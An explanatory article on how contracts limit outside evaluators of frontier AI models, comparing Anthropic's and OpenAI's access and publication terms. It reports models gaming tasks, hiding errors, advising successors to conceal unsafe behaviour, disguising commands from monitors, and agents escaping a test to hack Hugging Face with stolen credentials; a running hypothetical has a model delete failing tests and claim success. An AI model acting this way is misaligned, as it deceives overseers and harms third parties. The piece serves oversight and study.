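# Contractual limits that AI developers set on external audits of their systems

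## What is an external audit of an AI system, and what can a contract limit?

An external audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company that built it, by outsiders. In the strict sense, an audit also requires stated criteria and a conclusion that others can rely on. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of the most capable AI models now let outsiders examine some models before release and some internal safety practices. The outsiders usually sign a contract with the developer first. The contract can determine what they may examine, how long they have and how much the public will later read, so it affects how far anyone should trust the result.

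People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from verification and evaluation. The paper defines verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. It defines an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, that gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is warier of the term. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covers outside checks on developers' safety tests and expressly excludes "broader AI auditing practices". Financial auditors give the word a still stricter professional meaning. The neutral term is "external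 evaluator", which means a person or organisation outside the developer that examines its AI systems or safety practices, whether or not the work amounts to an audit.

### Why a contract comes first

An unreleased model runs on computers that the developer controls, so outsiders cannot query it until the developer gives them access. The developer also controls the model's training records, the logs of its use inside the company and the reports that staff file when something goes wrong. Unless a law gives outsiders a right of access, they need the developer's consent, and the developer can attach conditions to it.

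The record of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, suggests how much external audits depend on the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR produced twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The three with "no company involvement" all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families whose weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds) are public. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, also got access by agreement. In August 2024 it announced memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

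Brundage and colleagues expect outsiders to learn less and less from testing publicly released AI products. Developers may use some dangerous systems only in-house, or withhold details of risks to avoid helping criminals. When several models interact to produce an answer, the final answer shows little about how they reached it. More capable models may also deceive their testers or underperform on purpose.

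Developers and auditors negotiate the terms of an audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists engagement letters, rules of engagement and non-disclosure agreements as the usual legal instruments. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which someone who receives confidential information promises not to pass it on. The scope of an audit is the set of claims, models, periods and practices it covers. Access means the models, records, systems and staff that the evaluator may use within that scope. A contract can restrict either scope or access without tightly restricting the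 other.

### The first tests, in 2023

The practice began in early 2023, when METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. OpenAI described the terms for GPT-4 in its system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model. ARC had early access to several versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task). It also did not have the final version, which could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the risks.

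Many readers nonetheless took the exercise for an audit. METR later clarified that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called the tests "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or research collaborations. An NDA covered all of the work, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The developers had not formally committed to using the findings in their release decisions, and METR did not think its access was good enough for a proper evaluation.

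AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* disputed the belief that METR had a standing relationship with the developers, saying that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. METR's own list is consistent with this, as it has no entry between March 2023 and a report on GPT-4o in August 2024. Partnerships became regular only after that.

### Four kinds of examination

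People now use "audit" for four kinds of work, and a reader who confuses them will expect the wrong thing from the report.

The most familiar kind of external audit is testing, in which an evaluator gives the model tasks and records what it does. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its training) and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's reasoning traces, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. METR wanted to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR regarded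 neither figure as robust. It also said that tests of this kind cannot show whether further training is merely teaching models to evade the developer's monitoring. An evaluator needs deep access to the developer's internal systems to find that out.

Reviewing a risk report is closer to refereeing an academic paper. The developer argues in writing that some danger is low, and the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports that argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed the argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR read the report along with non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For an earlier review, in October 2025, METR received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's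 report, a draft of the company's internal critique of it, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer can find flaws in the reasoning this way without running the model, but has to rely on the developer for many of the underlying facts.

An incident investigation examines something that has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act through software tools) broke out of an OpenAI cyber-security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

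Embedded evaluation puts outsiders inside the developer for weeks or months, with tools and contacts similar to those of employees. METR's *Updates* records two early cases from 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents, and later a METR and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Embedded evaluation overlaps with incident investigation, since the Hugging Face investigators also worked in OpenAI's offices, but they had one event to explain, while an embedded team can follow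 whatever it finds.

### Self-reports and behaviour

In any kind of examination, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is honest has to compare its self-reports with its behaviour. A self-report is a model's statement about its own reasoning, aims, conduct or internal states. Behaviour is what the model did. If a coding model ends a job with the sentence "All tests passed", but the log of its commands shows that it deleted the one test that failed, its self-report was misleading.

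The Hugging Face investigation found that one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository at the company, with an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description. Someone who read only the description would have taken the change for routine maintenance, but the transcript showed that it was an attack.

Logs are better evidence than a model's own summary, but they can also be unreliable. METR estimated that an agent had deliberately disguised one command as another in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that some agents had tampered with records without leaving a trace.

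### What a contract can limit

A hypothetical case helps to separate the kinds of limit. Suppose a company has built a coding model and hires an evaluator to find out whether the model hides its mistakes. The model reports its failures honestly on short tasks, but on jobs that run for hours it deletes a failing test about one time in fifty and then reports that everything passed. Engineers at the company have already noticed this in a version they use in-house.

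A contract may limit which questions the evaluator examines. If the evaluator agrees to check only whether the model admits a mistake when a user asks about one, the model may pass every time, and the report will be accurate and reassuring. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The scope excluded whether the episode was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and how effective the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were.

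A contract can also limit which models and periods an audit covers. An evaluator who receives the checkpoint meant for customers may never test the in-house version, and one who may ask only about incidents since September will miss what the engineers saw in July. In 2023, ARC tested GPT-4 without access to the final version. Such limits can leave gaps in the findings even when there is a good reason for them. The Hugging Face investigators could not query the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

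Access to records and staff matters most in the invented case. An evaluator who saw only the model's closing messages would read "All tests passed" a thousand times and have no reason for suspicion. The command logs would show the deletions, and a short talk with the right engineer would show the evaluator where to look. Who picks the records also matters. At OpenAI, the investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts in which an agent had used the message board where the attack developed.

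Limited time makes rare problems easier to miss, partly because the evaluator can run fewer jobs. If the model deletes a test in one out of fifty long jobs, an evaluator with time for ten such jobs has an 82% chance of seeing no deletion (0.98 to the tenth power). The chance is still 13% after a hundred jobs and falls below 5% only after about 150. Charnock and colleagues call this a false negative, meaning that the problem exists but the evaluation does not find it. They note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations in their scheme take more than twenty working days.

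Tools that give an evaluator more access to the model can make up for some of the lost time. With "black-box" access, an evaluator sees only what the model writes. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each word. "White-box" access lets the evaluator inspect the model's inner workings and train it further. In the invented case, the word probabilities could show that the model had come close to deleting a test even in runs where it left the test alone.

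The choice of evaluator, and what the evaluator gets in return, can affect an audit's findings. The company might pick a firm that knows biology well but has never read an agent's logs. It might pick a competent firm that hopes for another contract and therefore writes of "occasional reporting errors". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which select their own reviewers. Declining a fee removes part of the problem. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR also said its staff were aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

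Finally, the contract can govern publication. Even if the evaluator finds the deletions, works out their rate and traces them to long jobs, the company may require redaction, the removal of specified information from a report that is otherwise published. If the company redacts both the rate and the in-house version, the public learns only that the model "sometimes misreports results". A stronger term is an approval right, which prevents publication until the developer consents. OpenAI had one over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says both sides informally understood that the review concerned only confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could lawfully have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the invented case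 too, readers could tell an honest model from a badly restricted test only if the evaluator were free to say what the contract had prevented it from examining.

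## What do developers let outside evaluators examine?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same that day. His promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack shook the AI field, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. Anthropic announced its terms in October and OpenAI in November, and the two companies differ a good deal in what they let outsiders see.

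Part of the difference comes from the phrase "employee-like access", which both companies could interpret as they liked. Large companies keep most secrets from most employees, so the phrase means little unless it specifies a type of employee. Anthropic chose its own risk assessors as the comparison. Mother Jones reported that METR, in a proposal published in October, chose an employee who studies similar questions and would typically have access to the company's code and training infrastructure. OpenAI promised "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" but did not specify a comparable employee.

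### Anthropic's terms

Under terms Anthropic set out on 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Evaluators who query a model from outside or receive a folder of documents have to know beforehand what to ask for. Those who can search the company's systems can follow references from one document to the next and find things that nobody thought to send them. In the invented case of the coding model that deletes failing tests, they might find the engineers' July messages about the problem without having known they existed.

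Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Without customer data, METR cannot check directly how Claude behaves with paying users, and presumably has to rely on what Anthropic tells it. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. It seldom matters for studying a model, but companies often ask lawyers to direct the investigation of a serious incident, which may make some of the findings privileged. Architecture means the design of the neural network, as distinct from its weights or training data. METR can study most behaviour without it, but the exclusion could matter more for judging whether a reasoning trace shows all the important steps, because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in words.

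These terms come from Anthropic's description, and METR did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. But the list of exclusions is short, and Anthropic published it in advance, so readers of METR's findings will know of three areas METR could not examine. Anthropic also described the findings as covering risks, incidents and the company's practices. METR can therefore examine whether the company does what it said it would, as well as how a particular model behaves.

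Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrowly scoped investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only those in the highest tier get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to the middle tier's. METR is in the highest tier and is so far the only evaluator with that much access.

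SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the risk report that Anthropic issued in August, and had already published a pilot review of the previous report. A specialist can judge well whether a written argument is sound by reading it, but a reviewer with one chapter cannot easily tell whether the company left out an experiment with awkward results. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

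Anthropic announced in September that it was also working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The arrangement would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early and more limited. It is in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

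### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It calls them "assessors" and describes the agreements as a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is offering access to source code, checkpoints, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with the staff who did the work. OpenAI and each assessor first agree on the scope of the evaluation, and the assessor then receives only the resources it needs for that scope.

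The public terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed. Apollo specialises in studying whether AI models deceive the people who oversee them, and six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, they will have roughly 500 working days in total. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had 18 working days between them, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first offered only two days on site.

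In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it wants to know whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. Alignment here means how far a model pursues the aims its developers intended. OpenAI's own findings give the concern some basis. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

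Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement at length, including the four claims that Apollo will assess. In plain words, they are:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try hard to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
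- If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will need different evidence for each claim. For the claim about training, it will have results from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. UA.News reports that these results include the scores and any available reasoning traces. If attempts that concealed an error regularly scored higher than honest ones, Apollo should be able to see it. Apollo can also query intermediate checkpoints, which may show when in training a bad habit appeared, something an evaluator could not learn from the finished model alone.

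Evaluations and red teaming can mislead because models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, as Apollo and OpenAI documented in earlier joint work. Records of real use inside the company partly avoid this problem, because the model is doing ordinary work. But the access OpenAI describes for this part consists of monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors". Apollo may have trouble finding misbehavior that no monitor flagged unless it can also search the unflagged records.

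Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and specific models and periods. This makes the claim about internal use hard to confirm. A single attempt at subversion would refute it, but finding none in the agreed models and months would not rule out attempts by other models, or earlier attempts by the same models. The restriction matters less for the claim about training incentives, provided that OpenAI and Apollo chose the models whose training raised the most concern.

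METR's agreement with OpenAI has a narrower subject than Apollo's but gives the evaluator more freedom in its methods. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from that run, along with the misalignment monitoring records and the "rollouts" (records of individual attempts at a task during training or evaluation). METR sets its own priorities within those limits. It can search the records, design an experiment to test a suspicion, and then search again. Apollo works from a fixed list of claims but can follow them through training, testing and use.

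METR's freedom to choose its methods is valuable because the most important failures may be ones nobody thought to list, but it does not help with anything outside the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for an alignment assessment, which calls for a broad survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. The number of such incidents is disputed. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

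OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on an assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models for misbehaviour. An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood attacked these systems in an exercise earlier in the year. OpenAI intends the new assessment to be broader, but the two organisations had not settled its scope at the time of OpenAI's announcement.

Transluce, a research lab, will assess the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs on models after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves towards users. In its first assessment, which lasts six weeks, Transluce will judge how good these evaluations are and how much they cover. It gets selected public and unreleased models, the evaluations and relevant results, data on model behaviour, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for some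 use. It can also talk to researchers who can explain the material. In the invented case, Transluce might notice that every honesty test uses a short task and that none would catch a model that deletes tests only on long jobs.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first assessment with about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Transluce would then have access to more models, deeper access to the evaluations, and information on how evaluation results affect release decisions. The first assessment lacks this information, so Transluce may be able to show that a test is weak without learning whether anyone at OpenAI relied on it.

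Goodfire has the least clearly defined task of the four. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse training runs with its own software. These researchers may detect signs of a problem that a model's written output does not reveal. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which he counts in favour of Goodfire's motives. The work is evaluation, not yet an audit, under the definitions in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

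### Information and staff that OpenAI may keep back

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo even when it falls within the agreed scope. UA.News and Mother Jones give the same three grounds:

- technical infeasibility
- security risks
- the protection of intellectual property

OpenAI has also undertaken not to withhold anything merely because it could be unfavourable to the company.

All three grounds have ordinary uses. In the Hugging Face case, encryption had put the main model out of the investigators' reach, and a company takes a risk each time it shares details of its defences with someone new. Intellectual property is the broadest ground, because almost any record of how a company trains its models contains something a competitor would want. The undertaking restricts OpenAI's motive for refusing, which outsiders can rarely observe. If OpenAI cited trade secrets to withhold the logs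 of an in-house version, Apollo could not directly check whether the logs were also embarrassing. Apollo's main protection is its right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, which should make a pattern of convenient refusals visible.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone outside the approved group approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reported. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees and can seek a formal statement from the company about something they learned informally. In the invented case, the engineer who noticed the deletions in July would be an obvious person to interview, and Apollo could ask to speak to her if it knew about her. If she approached Apollo herself, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI before she could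 explain what she saw.

OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team in many cases, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI has good security reasons to screen people who will see its unreleased models. The power to approve evaluators would also let it reject someone who had been troublesome before, though nobody has reported that it has done so.

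### The agreements compared

The table compares the terms that the companies and evaluators have made public. A dash means that no figure is known.

| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | People and time | Main limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
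| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | — | Lowest of three tiers; narrow scope |
| Anthropic and Faculty (in preparation) | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, and whether models behave as intended | — | More limited than METR's access |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four claims about whether models subvert controls | Six staff, four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees only |
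| OpenAI and METR, alignment | Misaligned behaviour in one large reinforcement learning run | — | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI and METR, monitoring (preliminary) | The systems that watch OpenAI's models | — | Scope still open in November |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Selected models; approved documents and researchers |
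| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals during training runs | — | "Deep access", which the parties have not defined |

The difference between the companies is clearest in their agreements with METR. Anthropic lets METR use the systems that risk assessors use, except for three kinds of material, while OpenAI limits it to the records of one training run. A record that nobody considered when drafting the contract is therefore probably open to METR at Anthropic but closed to it at OpenAI. This matters most for unexpected problems, since the people who draft a contract cannot list records of a failure they do not know about.

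### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

Many AI safety researchers think that developers do not let outside evaluators examine enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's four assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of them really seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI's descriptions of the assessments are consistent with her count. They mention researchers who can provide context for Apollo and for Transluce, but not for METR, although OpenAI did not present METR's list as complete. Von Arx also said that no assessor can read the company's Slack, where employees message one another. A worried engineer is more likely to mention a strange result there first than in a formal document. Von Arx values contact with staff for much the same reason, saying, "They tell you what you're missing."

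Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's primary function. Transluce comes closest, because it will look at the quality of OpenAI's tests and may later learn how they influence release decisions. But a company can ignore the results of excellent tests, and an assessor who sees only the tests would not find out. Mother Jones goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine or let it set different terms for each assessor.

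Some critics see value in the programme. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow, but regards the four projects as reasonable collaborations if they lead to something broader. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and the questions they will study, and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this. OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement under which AI companies accepted independent assessments of their safety controls. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

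OpenAI replied to the criticism that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns so that the industry can develop best practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen because they matter most for the safety claims in question.

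The reply is correct about standards. When OpenAI made its announcement, Anthropic's arrangement with METR and METR's own proposal were both about a month old, and neither binds anyone else. But the reply does not answer the complaint about the pledge, because Altman had already named a measure in September. OpenAI's plans for further work with Transluce and METR suggest that it may begin with small pilots before giving outsiders wide access, which would be reasonable. However, it has stated those plans only as intentions and has set no date by which any assessor will have the access of an employee.

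Apollo Research's position lies somewhere between the critics' and OpenAI's. Less than two months before the pilot, it argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that useful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It wrote that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

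By that argument, the pilot is a partial success for Apollo. It covers training and internal use, which final-checkpoint tests miss, but only under what Apollo calls "scoped rules of access". Apollo named it a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and, according to UA.News, described it as an ambitious first step towards broader access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, but this claim is unconfirmed. Apollo's announcement supports a weaker reading, that the pilot gives less than Apollo had asked for but Apollo thought it worth doing anyway.

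### The three dismissed researchers

The dispute over access also involves three former OpenAI safety researchers. Abdullahi (2026) reported on 2 October, in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, that the company had dismissed them over alleged mishandling of confidential information. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and the alleged offence was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the attack.

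All three researchers have publicly attacked the November terms. They say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide, and they regard the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, external auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of the NPR story, Korbak said that embedded auditing can achieve its purpose only if the outsiders have the access of an employee and are not simply "hired to do a specific job". He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly.

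OpenAI's allegation is mostly about what the three did with confidential information, while their statements are mostly about the terms it offers to evaluators. Their criticism of those terms could be right even if they broke a rule, though that would not excuse a serious breach. Dismissed employees have reasons to think badly of a former employer, but Balesni and Korbak also had direct knowledge of how OpenAI dealt with outside evaluators. Their complaint about narrow scope does not depend on trusting them, because OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope was narrow for METR.

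Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but he worries that they could discourage other employees from sharing information with outside safety researchers. Under Apollo's terms, an employee without prior approval can talk substantively with the evaluators only if OpenAI knows beforehand. Someone who has seen a model delete its failing tests would have to consider both that condition and the recent dismissal of three colleagues over an outside safety project.

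## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish?

Evaluators may need the developer's permission to disclose their findings. The public mostly learns about publication terms from announcements and news reports, which paraphrase them. In November 2025, however, OpenAI published some of its contract language in an appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. OpenAI described the passages as illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who test models before release. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they probably come from more than one contract, and a given evaluator may have agreed to only some of these terms.

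### OpenAI's contract language in 2025

One excerpt allows evaluators to use their work for research, education and academic publication on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written consent, and the evaluator must submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing or disclosing it.

The approval requirement applies even to a report that contains nothing confidential. The excerpt gives no grounds for refusal and no deadline for a decision, although the parts of the contract that OpenAI left out may do so. OpenAI said that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved several, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1, an earlier model. A check for accuracy can catch mistakes, since outsiders may misread a log or misunderstand a tool.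 But evaluators and developers may disagree about the facts that matter most. In the invented case of the coding model that deletes failing tests, the company might insist that the model had only removed an obsolete test, and it could use its approval right to hold the report back until the evaluator gave in.

The contracts define confidential information very broadly, covering anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research during the work. The definition also includes the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own work product, which would normally include notes, test results and the draft report. An evaluator can therefore publish almost nothing without OpenAI's consent, not even the fact that OpenAI had a right to approve the report. The contracts exempt information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, so evaluators can presumably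 discuss the passages that OpenAI has published, but the rest of each agreement stays confidential.

OpenAI also treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work the evaluator created or discovered using those models. The rule applies to each version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the date on which the evaluator proposes to publish.

### Quoting an unreleased model about itself

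Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the output of an unreleased model is confidential, and an evaluator needs written permission to quote it. For example, an evaluator might ask an unreleased version of the coding model why all the tests passed and get the reply, "I removed the one that was failing." The evaluator would need permission to publish that reply, even next to the command log showing that the test was removed.

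Publishing a paraphrase of the admission would also require permission, as would a statistic such as the share of runs in which the model admitted the deletion, because the evaluator learned both by using the model. Like the quotation, the log would need permission because the model wrote the commands in it. A company could allow the evaluator to publish only the quotation or only the log, and readers could then not compare the model's statements with its actions.

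The evaluator may still need permission to publish the answer after the company releases the model. If the company releases exactly the version that gave the answer, the special rule for unreleased models no longer applies, but the evaluator still needs approval for the report. Often the company releases a later version instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023, and the version the evaluator quoted remains unreleased. The evaluator could put the same question to the public version, whose answers are easier to publish, but further training may have changed the answer. If the answer was an admission of the deletion in September and a denial in November, users would want to know about the change, but without permission the evaluator might be able to publish only the denial.

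One of the excerpts lists exceptions to confidentiality:

- Information stops being confidential two years after its disclosure, unless it is a trade secret.
- Researchers may include information in a non-commercial publication if OpenAI approves it in writing or if it comes from a publicly available version of the technology.
- The duty does not cover information that was already public, that the recipient already had or properly received from someone else, or that colleagues without access developed independently.
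- The recipient may disclose what a law or court order requires, but has to try to limit the disclosure and let the other party take part in the proceedings.

The two-year limit would let an evaluator who obtained the model's answer in November 2025 publish it in November 2027. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A one-line admission about a deleted test would not obviously qualify, but a long reasoning trace might, because competitors can train their own models on such text. The limit appears in only one excerpt, which lacks the general approval requirement, so an evaluator with a different contract may have no set date after which it can publish. After two years the company will probably have replaced the model, which makes the finding much less useful to anyone deciding whether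 to rely on the model.

### Approval, redaction and the right to object

Other publication terms are less restrictive. A questionnaire for AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) lists a range of terms. The least restrictive lets evaluators publish without prior approval once the model is out, and the most restrictive keeps the findings inside the company. Under the terms in between, the company may review and possibly redact an independent report, reproduce it in full in the model's documentation, publish the report after a review, or write its own summary of the findings. The agreements of late 2026 also differ in what evaluators may tell readers about missing parts.

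An approval right is the strongest control short of complete secrecy, because the company can reject a whole report without objecting to any particular sentence, or fail to answer until the findings are out of date. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a milder control, "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, this usually means a delay that gives a company time to fix a flaw before attackers can read about it. Such a delay does not amount to an approval right as long as it has an end date that the company cannot keep postponing.

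A right of redaction lets a company remove passages from a report but not block its publication. How much this protects the evaluator depends on what the company may remove. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so the right could cover most of the evidence. But METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

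METR's embedded team at Anthropic has better terms. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early version of the Reuters story, gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. METR normally cannot see most of this material anyway, so redactions would seldom matter if these were the only categories.

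The grounds for redaction may go beyond these three examples, though. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information that the company cannot share publicly. If these are also grounds for redaction, the right to redact is much wider, because the best evidence of why a model hides its mistakes may be a record of how the company trained it.

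METR thus works at Anthropic under two sets of publication terms. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the work behind the November assessment of research speed began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Readers therefore cannot tell which terms apply to a report just from seeing that it involves METR and Anthropic.

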